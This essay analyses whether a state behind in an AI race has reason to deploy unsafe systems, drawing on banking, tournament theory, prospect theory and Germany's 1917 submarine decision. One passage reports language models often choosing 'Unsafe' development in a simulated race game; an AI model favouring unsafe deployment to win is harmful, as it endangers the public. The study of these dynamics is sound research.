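# Do winner-take-all beliefs about AI make a losing state gamble?

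## Why an actor that is losing may prefer a riskier bet

States that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) are rarely equally advanced. The laggard, whose systems are less capable than the leader's, has to decide how much risk to take to catch up. It can wait until its engineers know how to build the next system safely, or it can build and use that system now and hope it is safe. The question is whether a level-headed government in the laggard's position has any reason to take the reckless option, and whether believing that the first state to reach the most advanced AI wins permanently would give it one.

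Being behind is probably not enough to make a state gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states deciding when to deploy a technology whose dangers they all share and have not yet learned to limit. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners "to gamble for advantage". Among bitter enemies, the shared danger can fall when the laggard catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

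This pull towards risk comes from losing, which makes it different from the general pressure to race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models rivals who deploy an unsafe system because each wants to do so before the other, and that pressure acts on both of them, whoever is ahead. The example of a bank helps show how losing could make a worse bet look better.

### The nearly insolvent bank

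Gambling for resurrection means choosing a risky course because the actor faces ruin or removal anyway and only an unlikely success would save it. The standard example is a bank close to failure.

If a bank has assets worth 100 and debts of 100, selling everything today would leave its owners with nothing. For the coming year, the bank can hold safe assets that will still be worth 100, or it can make a bet with even odds of adding 30 to its assets or losing 30. The assets average 100 in both cases, so the bet adds no value overall. The owners still prefer the bet, because they would keep the 30 if it won and the bank's creditors would bear the loss if it failed.

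| Course | Assets at the end | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe assets | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Bet, if it wins | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Bet, if it loses | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Bet, on average | 100 | 85 | 15 |

The owners expect 15 from the bet and 0 from the safe option. Their 15 comes from the creditors, who expect 85 from the bet instead of the 100 they would get from the safe option.

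Limited liability protects the owners. Under this legal rule, they can lose no more than they put in, and creditors or the public bear any losses beyond that. Without the rule, the owners would have to cover the shortfall of 30 themselves. They would then have an even chance of gaining or losing 30, which averages to 0, so they would have no reason to prefer the bet.

The safe course and the bet have the same average outcome and differ only in variance, which measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. (It is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for the safe assets and 900 for the bet.) Owners with limited liability prefer more variance because their payoff is zero until the assets are worth more than 100, and then rises one for one with the value of the assets. If the assets start at 100, a gain of 30 brings the owners 30 and a loss of 30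 costs them nothing. Such a payoff is called convex because it curves upward when plotted against the value of the assets. A gain adds more than an equal loss takes away, so a wider spread of outcomes raises the expected payoff.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. With a convex payoff, the average of the payoffs is at least as high as the payoff from the average outcome:

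E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

Here X is the uncertain outcome, f(X) is the payoff from that outcome, and E is the average weighted by probability. For the bank, X is the value of the assets, and f(X) is the amount by which they exceed 100, or zero if they don't. The right-hand side is 0, because the average outcome is 100, which pays the owners nothing. The left-hand side is the owners' average payoff, half of 30 plus half of 0, which is 15.

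The words "at least" are needed because the two sides are equal when the payoff is a straight line across the whole range of the bet. Suppose the same bank had assets of 150. Its owners could keep 50 for certain, or make the bet and end with 80 or 20, which averages 50. They gain nothing from the spread, because even the worse outcome is not bad enough for limited liability to come into play. The incentive to gamble arises when the bank is close enough to insolvency that a losing bet could leave it unable to repay its debts.

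When a firm is deeply insolvent, only a large bet can help its owners. With assets of 60 and debts of 100, a bet that gains or loses 30 is useless to them, since even a win leaves assets of 90, all of which go to the creditors. A bet that gains or loses 60 would leave 120 or nothing, so at even odds the owners would expect 10. The further assets fall below debts, the larger the bet must be to be worth anything to the owners, and an actor that can't find a large enough bet has no reason to gamble. This may be one way to understand why the weak laggard in the model of Stafford and colleagues holds back while the stronger one cuts corners.

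### Bets that destroy value

In finance, the idea goes back to the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976), who asked why large companies aren't funded almost entirely by debt. They observe that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the entrepreneur had invested only $10,000. The owner would have a strong incentive to pick ventures with a huge payoff and a tiny chance of success, because he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare him to someone playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate, with very little of his own at stake.

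They compare two projects with the same cost and the same total value, one of which has a higher variance. The owner promises lenders the safer project, sells them bonds on that promise, and then switches to the riskier one. His shares gain as much value as the bonds lose, because shares in an indebted firm work like a call option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. The shareholders can in effect buy the firm back from the lenders by paying off the debt, and they will do so only if the firm turns out to be worth more than it owes. An option gains value as the spread of outcomes widens, since its holder can decline to use it when things go badly.

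Jensen and Meckling then point out that the owner may prefer the riskier project even when it is worth less, which matters more for states than the option arithmetic does. Suppose the bank with assets and debts of 100 takes a bet in which a win still leaves 130, but a loss now leaves 50. The assets now average 90, so the bet destroys 10. The owners still receive 30 or 0, and still expect 15, while the creditors expect 75. In the terms of the 1976 paper, the owners gain whenever the wealth they take from the creditors (25 in this case) exceeds the value that the project destroys (10), and their gain is the difference. A losing actor with this payoff would accept a gamble that makes the whole group worse off, even if it calculated correctly.

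Lenders who expect the switch pay less for the bonds at the outset, so the owner bears the cost of his own temptation. They can also write limits on his conduct into the loan, but Jensen and Meckling doubt that such limits can be complete, since lenders would almost have to manage the firm themselves to rule out every risky decision. The temptation should be strongest where the people who stand to lose have little reason to watch, as with insured depositors. In the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal insurance covered the deposits, and many savings and loans bought riskier assets as their own net worth shrank.

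Yet actors with an incentive to gamble do not always do so. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, examined American banks in financial distress during 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that they mostly became more cautious. They slowed their lending, issued new shares, cut dividends and lowered the rates they paid on deposits. The shift was about as large in both periods despite considerable differences in regulation, which suggests to the three economists that something other than regulation makes managers cautious. Because banks are the textbook case of gambling for resurrection, this finding weakens the case for predicting an actor's behaviour from its payoffs alone.

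People playing a race game behaved more as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. The researchers found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, after null results on their two preregistered hypotheses, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction and needs further testing.

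### A floor under losses and a jump at the finishing line

The bank's payoff rewards variance because it has a floor, a point below which the owners lose nothing more. A payoff can also reward variance because it has a jump, a sudden rise in reward at a finishing line. People easily confuse the two because both make a long shot attractive, but only a floor limits how much a bad outcome hurts.

In a version of the example with a jump but no floor, the bank's owners have no limited liability and must cover every loss themselves, but a buyer has promised them a bonus of 40 if the assets reach 120 by the end of the year. Safe assets bring the owners 0. The even bet of plus or minus 30 brings them 70 if it wins (30 plus the bonus) and costs them 30 if it loses, for an average gain of 20. They therefore take the bet even without protection from losses.

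If a lost bet costs the bank more, say 80, the owners chasing the bonus face plus 70 or minus 80, an average of minus 5, and they decline. Owners with limited liability and no bonus would still take the bet and expect 15 from it, even if losing wiped out every asset the bank had. A floor makes the size of the loss irrelevant to the person choosing, but a large enough loss will outweigh a jump.

A jump in the payoff has the opposite effect on owners who are just past the line. Suppose the assets already stand at 125, enough to earn the bonus. Doing nothing gives the owners 65. The even bet of 30 gives them 95 if it wins and, because they lose the bonus, minus 5 if it loses, for an average of 45, so they prefer not to bet. A payoff with a jump is therefore not convex along its whole length, and Jensen's inequality does not hold for it everywhere. It acts like a convex payoff for somebody a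 little short of the line and like a concave one for somebody a little past it, which is roughly the difference between a laggard and a leader in any contest for first place.

Floors and jumps often occur together. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, applied the idea to international relations with a formal model of leaders who continue a failing war because stopping it would cost them office. Removal is the floor, since a leader can lose office only once, and keeping office is the jump. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, derive a smoother version, an S-curve along which a leader seeks risk when the likely outcomes are bad and avoids it when they are good.

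Goemans and Fey also describe how a government at war can choose a strategy with more variable outcomes. Its army can strip one stretch of the front to mass soldiers at another, where it may break through, but the enemy may break through the weakened stretch. Or it can try something new, such as an untested weapon. A laggard in AI makes the same type of choice when it deploys a system before its engineers have learned how to control the dangers.

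### What the laggard might be betting on

People usually think of the prize as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions vary, but a workable one from Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) is AI systems that can match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. This definition specifies a level of ability but not who gains from reaching it, or for how long.

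The further claim is that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". For a state, this means a lead in technology or power large enough to dominate all rivals. The definition doesn't require the domination to last for any minimum time. The idea that it would last comes from how people talk about the race. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes a belief in Washington that whoever finishes first "wins a permanent strategic advantage". In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he says key elements of this story need closer examination. *Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a starker version in which the winner's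 monopoly lasts for a nearly infinite time and the loser's position is fatal.

In a winner-take-all contest, first place receives the whole prize, however small the winning margin. An actor that believes it is in such a contest therefore sees a jump in its payoff at the point where it takes first place. An actor just short of first place resembles the owners chasing their bonus.

Limited liability shifts risk to creditors rather than removing it, as Jensen and Meckling point out. Governments do borrow, and some of them default, but their bondholders do not take over the damage when a weapon fails or an unsafe AI system runs out of control. That damage falls on the state's own people and institutions. Some of it may also fall on the rival and on bystanders, but even if a ruthless government did not care about them, their suffering would not reduce its own losses. With no creditors to absorb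 these losses, a state is in the position of the owners who must cover every shortfall themselves. Those owners had no reason to take the plain even bet and good reason to refuse the one that destroyed value. If a losing state still has a convex payoff, the convexity must come from something other than limited liability.

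## How a prize that goes only to the winner rewards variance

A prize that goes only to the winner can create that convexity even when no law protects the loser. A state that finishes slightly behind receives the same as one that finishes far behind. If a state that is behind tries something unpredictable, it may move into first place if the attempt goes well, and if it goes badly, the state still finishes second, as it already expected.

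### A laggard one unit behind

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the laggard expects to finish a race one unit of capability behind the leader. The final gap follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its standard deviation, a measure of spread equal to the square root of the variance, is also one unit. The laggard wins only if the result is at least one standard deviation better than it expects, which happens 15.9% of the time.

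The laggard could instead build its next system around an untested design, which is no better on average but much less predictable. If this raises the standard deviation of the gap to 2, the laggard can win by doing only half a standard deviation better than it expects. Its chance of winning rises from 15.9% to 30.9%.

The general formula is

P(laggard wins) = Φ(−d/σ)

where d is the distance by which the laggard expects to lose, σ is the standard deviation of the gap, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the ratio of d to σ matters. The laggard can shrink it by catching up or by making the result less predictable. The leader wants the same ratio to be as large as possible, so it prefers the course with the least variance.

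Like the bank's owners who took a bet that destroyed value, the laggard will even accept a course that is worse on average to get more variance. If the untested design also lowers its average progress by half a unit, the laggard expects to finish 1.5 units behind, but it still wins 22.7% of the time. It would have to lose a full unit of average progress before its chance of winning fell back to 15.9%.

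How much variance helps depends on how far behind the laggard is.

| Units behind | Chance of winning with standard deviation 1 | Chance of winning with standard deviation 2 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42.1% | 46.0% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3 |

A laggard that has almost caught up gains little from extra variance, because it already wins nearly half the time and, if outcomes follow a bell curve, more variance can never raise its chance of winning above 50%. A laggard four units behind also gains little, because it rarely finishes first even with the wider spread. If the risky course means giving up money or allies as well as progress, the states with the most reason to choose it are those a moderate distance behind.

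### Why caution may not help

Risk aversion usually protects people from bad bets. A risk-averse owner would turn down an even chance of gaining or losing 30, because losing 30 would hurt more than gaining 30 would help. But in a contest with only two outcomes, risk aversion makes no difference. If u measures how much the laggard values an outcome and p is its chance of winning, its expected value is

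u(lose) + p × [u(win) − u(lose)]

As long as the laggard prefers winning to losing, a higher p is better whatever the shape of u, so a timid government and a reckless one would both choose the course with the better chance of winning. This no longer holds if the risky course can also end in a disaster worse than losing, because there are then three outcomes to compare.

It also breaks down if the margin of defeat matters. Suppose each unit of the final gap is worth 1 to the side that gains it, with no limit in either direction, and first place brings an additional prize. The laggard's losses now have no floor. If it cares only about the average payoff, it still prefers the wider spread when this doesn't reduce its progress, because good and bad surprises in the size of the gap cancel out and its chance of the prize rises by 15 percentage points. If the wider spread reduces its progress by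 half a unit, that chance rises by only 6.8 percentage points, so the laggard gambles only when the prize is worth more than about 7.4 units. As with the owners chasing their bonus, the prize is enough to make a laggard gamble if it is large compared with everything else at stake.

Once there are more than two outcomes, a risk-averse actor may turn down a gamble even though its payoff is convex. The economist Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse actor more willing to take risks, contrary to the common belief that stock options always do. For example, suppose the bank from the previous section has assets of 115 and debts of 100. Its owners can keep 15 for certain, or take an even bet that adds or subtracts 30 and leaves them with 45 or nothing, an average of 22.5. Owners who care only about the average take the bet. Owners who value money by its square root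 decline it, because their dislike of ending with nothing outweighs the higher average. The certain 15 is worth 3.87 to them and the bet only 3.35.

A state's defeat would probably come in degrees. A government that thinks a close second is much better than a distant one can reasonably be cautious, even if first place is worth much more than either.

### Which gambles help

Economists once assumed that winner-take-all contests favour people who like risk. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested this assumption by modelling which lotteries spread through a population as it evolves. Each player inherits a preferred lottery and is placed in a group, and the player with the highest draw in each group produces all of that group's offspring.

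When two players compete, more variance helps only if it makes a score above the opponent's more likely. In one of the paper's examples, a player who always scores 1 meets a rival who scores 1.5 two times in three and 0 otherwise. Both average 1, but the rival wins two contests out of three. In another, the rival scores 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 otherwise. The rival still averages 1, with more than twice the variance, but now loses two contests out of three.

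Being behind changes which lottery is best. If the opponent is certain to score 2 instead of 1, the lottery that tops out at 1.5 can never win, while the one that sometimes reaches 2.5 wins a third of the time. Competing against many others has a similar effect, because at least one of them is likely to score very high. Dekel and Scotchmer find that large groups favour a form of risk-taking, in which the lottery with the better chance of an extremely good result succeeds. A race between two states has only two competitors, so the general claim that such contests reward risk-takers gives little reason to expect a gamble, and the reason has to come from one state being behind.

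To catch up, the laggard also has to bet on something different from the leader. If both states bet on the same line of research, a breakthrough helps both and the gap hardly changes. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models a race in which each player chooses how to allocate a fixed amount of resources. The laggard picks a different, less promising path so that its results are less correlated with the leader's, and on average it falls further behind.

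A laggard can improve its chance of winning by taking a different path from the leader, even if that path slows its expected progress. Suppose each side's result has a standard deviation of 1 and the laggard expects to finish one unit behind. If both follow the same path and their results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.45, and the laggard wins 1.3% of the time. On an unrelated path, it wins 24.0% of the time, or 14.4% if that path sets it back another half a unit. If the leader can see what the laggard is trying and copy it, the results become correlated again and the gamble loses most of its value.

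### Gambling when nobody is behind

Players in a contest sometimes take risks for reasons unrelated to losing. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, models a tournament in which workers choose how hard to work and how variable to make their results. In the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no player wants to change alone), the workers take excessive risks and put in little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that players take risks because both can avoid working hard when the outcome depends more on luck and less on differences in effort. Hvide finds that giving the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output can restore high effort and low risk.

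This motive probably doesn't matter much in a race between states, which seem eager to spend on AI. Letting players choose their own risks also doesn't always lead to low effort. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025) studies contests in which players choose their effort and the distribution of the shocks to their output, and concludes that giving the whole prize to the top performer produces the most effort for many kinds of cost functions. However, winner-take-all rewards do seem to prolong gambling. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021), players decide when to stop a random process, and they continue longest when only the winner receives anything. If the process drifts downwards, the extra gambling also lowers their average performance.

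In the work on overconfident players, risk-taking depends on the position a player thinks it holds. Two evenly matched players who each wrongly believe they are the favourite may take less risk than two who judge their abilities correctly, because each thinks luck could only turn a win into a loss. By the same reasoning, a state that is ahead but believes it is behind has the laggard's incentive to gamble.

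### Races with many rounds

The one-unit example has a fixed finishing date, but states compete year after year and can change course as the gap changes. Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003) models a race with no fixed end, in which players repeatedly choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. It derives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the low-variance technology and the laggard the high-variance one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* similarly finds that in a race with two stages of innovation, a follower is more likely than a leader to take the riskier path.

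Cabral and Anderson, in *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* (2007), show that repeated competition can produce this pattern even without a finishing line. At every moment, each player receives a payoff that rises smoothly with its lead but stays between a lower and an upper limit. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. The limits help explain this, because a player near the lower one has little left to lose from a further setback and a lot to gain from a recovery, while the reverse is true near the upper one. Under a further condition, both players, including the leader, take risks while neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

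Players in that model can't leave the race or improve their average progress. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, allows for both. Two players pay a running cost for as long as they compete, and each player's progress k changes according to

dk = (1 + aπ)dt + aσdw

Here dt is a short interval of time and dw is a random shock. A player who plays safe sets a to 0 and advances at a steady rate of 1. A player who takes the risk sets a to 1, which changes the average rate by π and adds random swings of size σ. The decisive breakthrough comes at an unpredictable time, and whoever is ahead when it comes takes the whole prize.

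In equilibrium, the follower in Liu's model always takes the risky move, however bad its average return, until it falls so far behind that it drops out. If both players play safe, they advance at the same speed, so a careful follower never closes the gap and never wins. The result is so strong because of this assumption, and it applies less well to a state that could catch up by steady work or by copying the leader.

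A larger prize keeps the follower in the race longer. When the risky move is no better on average than the safe one, the distance the follower can fall behind before giving up grows with the prize relative to the running cost, without limit. A government that thought first place was worth almost everything would therefore keep gambling from positions where it would otherwise concede. If there were no risky move, the follower would quit as soon as it was even slightly behind.

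In Liu's model, the leader avoids a gamble that lowers its average progress. If the gamble raises average progress a lot, both players always take it. For gambles in between, the leader plays safe while the race is close and starts taking risks once the follower is about to give up, hoping to drive it out. By then the lead is so large that the leader is unlikely to lose first place if the gamble fails. The bigger the prize relative to the running cost, the better the gamble must be for the leader to take it at every stage of the race. A belief in a huge prize can therefore make the follower more persistent and the leader more careful.

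### What people do in contests

Experiments give these theories some support. In 2010 the economists Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka reported a laboratory tournament in which two players chose simultaneously between a safe and a risky strategy. The economists studied the size of one player's lead and how closely the two risky results moved together, both of which matter in the calculations above. Participants mostly played as the theory predicted.

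Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) studied records from weightlifting competitions. Lifters announce the weight they will attempt, so the economists could separate the risk a lifter took from the result. Lifters just behind the leaders took the greatest risks, and those further down the ranking took smaller ones. The one-unit example follows the same pattern, with the gain from variance largest at a moderate distance behind.

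Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) point to similar behaviour in business and sport, such as mutual funds that take excessive risks to get onto year-end lists of top performers, and sports clubs that nearly go bankrupt trying to win. None of these cases involved a choice between speed and safety over many rounds, which the experiment on AI races was designed to study.

### The AI race experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han in July 2026, describes an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played companies competing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player chose.

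From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied. A player's risk of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only a winner or a player who tied for first place could suffer one.

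Two of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed, and both concerned risk. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates of Unsafe play were almost identical. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, and it did not. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which people chose Unsafe somewhat more often than in the other two.

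The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In their fullest regression, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe (p = 0.048). This estimate was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) when they left out what the participant had done in the first round. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the same regressions suggest that leaders were slightly more likely than laggards to choose it again. In simpler regressions that don't let the effect of a lead vary with the previous round's choices, being ahead has a weakly positive overall effect on choosing Unsafe, the opposite of what the study's title suggests.

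The other player's last move was a better predictor. In the two fullest regressions, participants who had just played safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. Even this result depends on the method. In a regression of the type Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the opponent's move and the player's position both narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.057 and 0.064). The researchers also warn that these are associations, not causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players did before it.

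The rule about setbacks makes the findings harder to apply to states. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a setback. A player who is certain to win gives up about 10 points of expected prize for an extra 1.4 points in the round. A player who is certain to lose gains the 1.4 points at no risk, whereas a state that lost the race after deploying an unsafe system would still be exposed to an accident. The game therefore protects players who are behind, much as limited liability does, in addition to offering a jump in payoff for first place, and nobody can tell from the results which of the two made people gamble.

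Unsafe development in this game also doesn't make progress less predictable, since it always adds exactly half a step more than Safe. Participants had to trade speed against the risk of a setback, which resembles the worry about AI races more than the theory of choosing variance. A cleaner test would apply the setback to losers as well and preregister the prediction about position.

### Language models in the same game

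*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) reports how large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, played the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose it 17% of the time, two of Anthropic's Claude models 22% and 33%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

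The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it led. When the researchers added a sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50.2%) than when it led (63.2%). Without that sentence, GPT-5.4-nano, another OpenAI model, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

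It is unclear whether the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one model in detail, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The researchers did not test the other models this way, and they call their findings exploratory. A player that loses track of who is ahead can't respond to its position as the theory describes, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether laggards gamble. The results do suggest that language models are a poor substitute for people in this kind of study, at least for now.

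### Prospect theory

Prospect theory offers another explanation for why losing actors take risks, one that does not need a convex payoff. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in 1979, after finding that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now or what they think they should have. Most people are cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred the gamble to the certain loss.

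In prospect theory, each additional unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the pain of a loss grows roughly with its size raised to the power 0.88. Suppose a laggard takes equality with the leader as its reference point and is 30 units behind. It can stay there or take an even bet that will either close the gap or double it. The average loss is 30 either way, and there is no prize for drawing level. The pain of staying put is 19.9 and the average pain of the bet is 18.4, so the laggard takes the bet. This curve resembles part of the S-curve that Goemans and Fey derived for leaders at war, but they derived theirs from what a leader can gain or lose in office, not from how people feel about losing.

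Either a convex payoff or prospect theory could explain the behaviour of people who fall behind in the AI race experiment. Participants' general taste for risk did not predict their choices, but that is weak evidence against prospect theory, which is about how the same person's attitude to risk changes between gains and losses. The distressed American banks that became more cautious are evidence against both explanations, since their owners had a convex payoff and their managers were presumably facing losses.

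The two explanations differ in what would stop a laggard from gambling. If the prize causes the gambling, the laggard should become more careful once it stops believing that first place is worth so much more than second. If a feeling of loss causes it, a government might keep taking risks even after learning that second place is tolerable, because it still compares itself with the position it used to hold or thinks it deserves. A government that has long accepted being second would have no loss to recover, but it might still gamble if it believed that the winner would take everything.

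## What could stand in for limited liability when the gambler is a state

A prize for first place gives a laggard a reason to take risks, but it doesn't reduce the loss if they go wrong. A state could have something like the protection of the bank's owners if the people deciding for it escaped most of the damage from a failed gamble. That damage might fall on the state's citizens or on other countries, or the state might already face a defeat so complete that it had nothing more to lose.

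### Leaders who will lose office anyway

The people who decide on a state's behalf don't bear the consequences of most of its mistakes. Downs and Rocke treat war as a problem between a head of state and the constituents who can remove him. He knows more than they do about how a war is likely to go, and they can't be sure whether he is adventurous or timid by temperament. They can see the result, so they keep a leader whose war turns out acceptably and remove one whose war goes badly.

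This rule discourages an adventurous leader from starting wars that his constituents would not want. Once a war is under way, however, the rule can make things worse. If the war is going so badly that stopping would cost the leader his office, he will fight on, because only a recovery would save him and his constituents have no further penalty for heavier losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that if a leader ends a failing war today, his country loses 10 and he loses office. If he fights on, there is a 20% chance of a recovery in which the country loses nothing and he stays in office, and an 80% chance of a defeat in which the country loses 30 and he loses office. Continuing the war raises the country's average loss from 10 to 24, but it also raises the leader's chance of staying in office from zero to 20%. He is in the position of the bank's owners, with his citizens as the creditors.

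A losing leader often risks exile, prison or death as well as removal from office. The threat of such punishment restrains him only if the punishment grows with the size of the defeat. Suppose office is worth 1 to him and punishment is worth −c. Stopping means a modest defeat, while fighting on gives him a 0.2 chance of keeping office and a 0.8 chance of a heavy defeat. If only a heavy defeat brings punishment, stopping is worth 0 and fighting on is worth 0.2 − 0.8c, so he stops if c is more than a quarter. But if even a modest defeat brings the same punishment, stopping is worth −c and fighting on is better by 0.2(1 + c), so a harsher punishment makes him keener to fight.

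In *War and Punishment*, Goemans (2000) examined how leaders consider the effects of a war on domestic politics and their own fates. He argues that the leaders most likely to gamble run regimes somewhere between democracy and full dictatorship. These regimes shut much of the population out of power but can't fully repress it, so their leaders expect even a modest defeat to bring both loss of office and further punishment. A more repressive dictator can often stay in power after a modest defeat, and a democratic leader who loses office usually isn't punished further.

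### Why a losing leader may prefer an all-or-nothing bet

Goemans and Fey get a similar result in a model with no hidden information, where everyone knows how the war is going. Supporters can't credibly promise to keep a leader who does badly, because once the bad result arrives they have no reason to honour the promise. They would be better off if they could commit to forgiving a leader who started from a weak position.

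The outcome x in this model runs from 0, total defeat, to 1, total victory. In the simplest case, each of the n people whose support matters backs the leader with probability x, and he needs a majority. The paper approximates his chance of keeping office with Φ, the bell-curve function from the one-unit example:

P(keeps office) = Φ(√n × (x − ½))

If 100 people matter and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.4, the leader has a 15.9% chance of survival. An even gamble between 0.3 and 0.5 would raise that chance to 26.1%. A leader heading for 0.6 has an 84.1% chance, and a gamble of the same size would cut it to 73.9%.

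The losing leader can do much better than this with a larger gamble. If he can choose any gamble that still averages 0.4, his best choice is roughly a 62% chance of an outcome of 0.64 and a 38% chance of total defeat, which raises his chance of survival to about 57%. Accepting total defeat if he fails lets him make success more likely without changing the average. For him, though perhaps not for his country, total defeat is hardly worse than the modest defeat he already expects.

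The rival could prevent this gamble by offering better terms. It would have to offer the losing side an outcome of about 0.52, although the war as it stands would bring that side only 0.4. Goemans and Fey show that the rival will offer this much only if the outcome matters more to its own leader's supporters than to the losing leader's, and that otherwise it lets the losing side gamble.

### Germany's submarine decision

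Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany in the winter of 1916–17. In December, the new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, set out peace terms that British leaders knew Germany would not accept. On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders decided to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. They hoped to cut off enough of Britain's shipping to make it negotiate, but they knew the campaign would probably bring the United States into the war.

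An ordinary compromise peace looked dangerous to Germany's ruling class. It refused to share power with the working class, so it needed annexed land and payments from defeated enemies to reward people for their sacrifices. A peace that brought only higher taxes might lead to revolution. British leaders could reward their population by extending the vote, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. Their hold on power therefore depended less on the terms of peace.

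The German leaders seem to have understood the odds. Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing bet. General Ludendorff, who directed the war with General Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on. When the chancellor asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked what he expected by autumn if Germany had not used its submarines and had to beg for peace. The day before the decision, Hindenburg told his colleagues, "We count upon war with America".

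Goemans and Fey also consider two rival explanations. Germany might have wanted to signal its resolve, but it had already begun such campaigns in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain was unlikely to learn anything new from a third. Or its leaders might have wanted better terms because they doubted their enemies would keep a peace agreement. But Germany was willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions, even though doing so would have made a future French or British attack harder to resist.

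The two political scientists chose this single case partly because the gamble arguably changed the course of history, and they say it can't replace a test on many wars. Some of the testimony comes from memoirs that German leaders published after the defeat, when they had good reason to claim they'd had no alternative. The naval authorities also assured the chancellor that they could weaken Britain badly before American help arrived. If the generals believed this, overconfidence could explain much of the decision. The campaign did bring the United States into the war, and in November 1918 the German emperor lost his throne and went into exile.

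### What would have to be true in Washington and Beijing

A leader's personal stake could cause a gamble on AI only if his hold on office depended on the race. He would have to expect the result to come while he was still in power, and believe that his present course would end in his removal. He would also have to expect a disaster to leave him no worse off than an ordinary defeat. This last condition is much harder to meet with AI than with a foreign war, because an out-of-control AI system might kill him too.

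The American constitution bars a second-term president from running again, so voters can't threaten to remove him. He may still care about his party and his legacy, but a catastrophe would probably damage both more than coming second would. China abolished its presidential term limits in 2018, so its leader is more likely to still be in office when the result of the race is clear. But the Communist Party controls the police and the press, and it could probably survive the news that American companies had built better AI.

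Neither government is the kind that Goemans considers most likely to gamble, but his argument is about war. Goemans and Fey also suggest that a leader who answers to a larger group may take more risks when losing and fewer when winning, because a larger group (n) makes the curve in their formula steeper. This would apply most to democracies, but they leave the question to later research.

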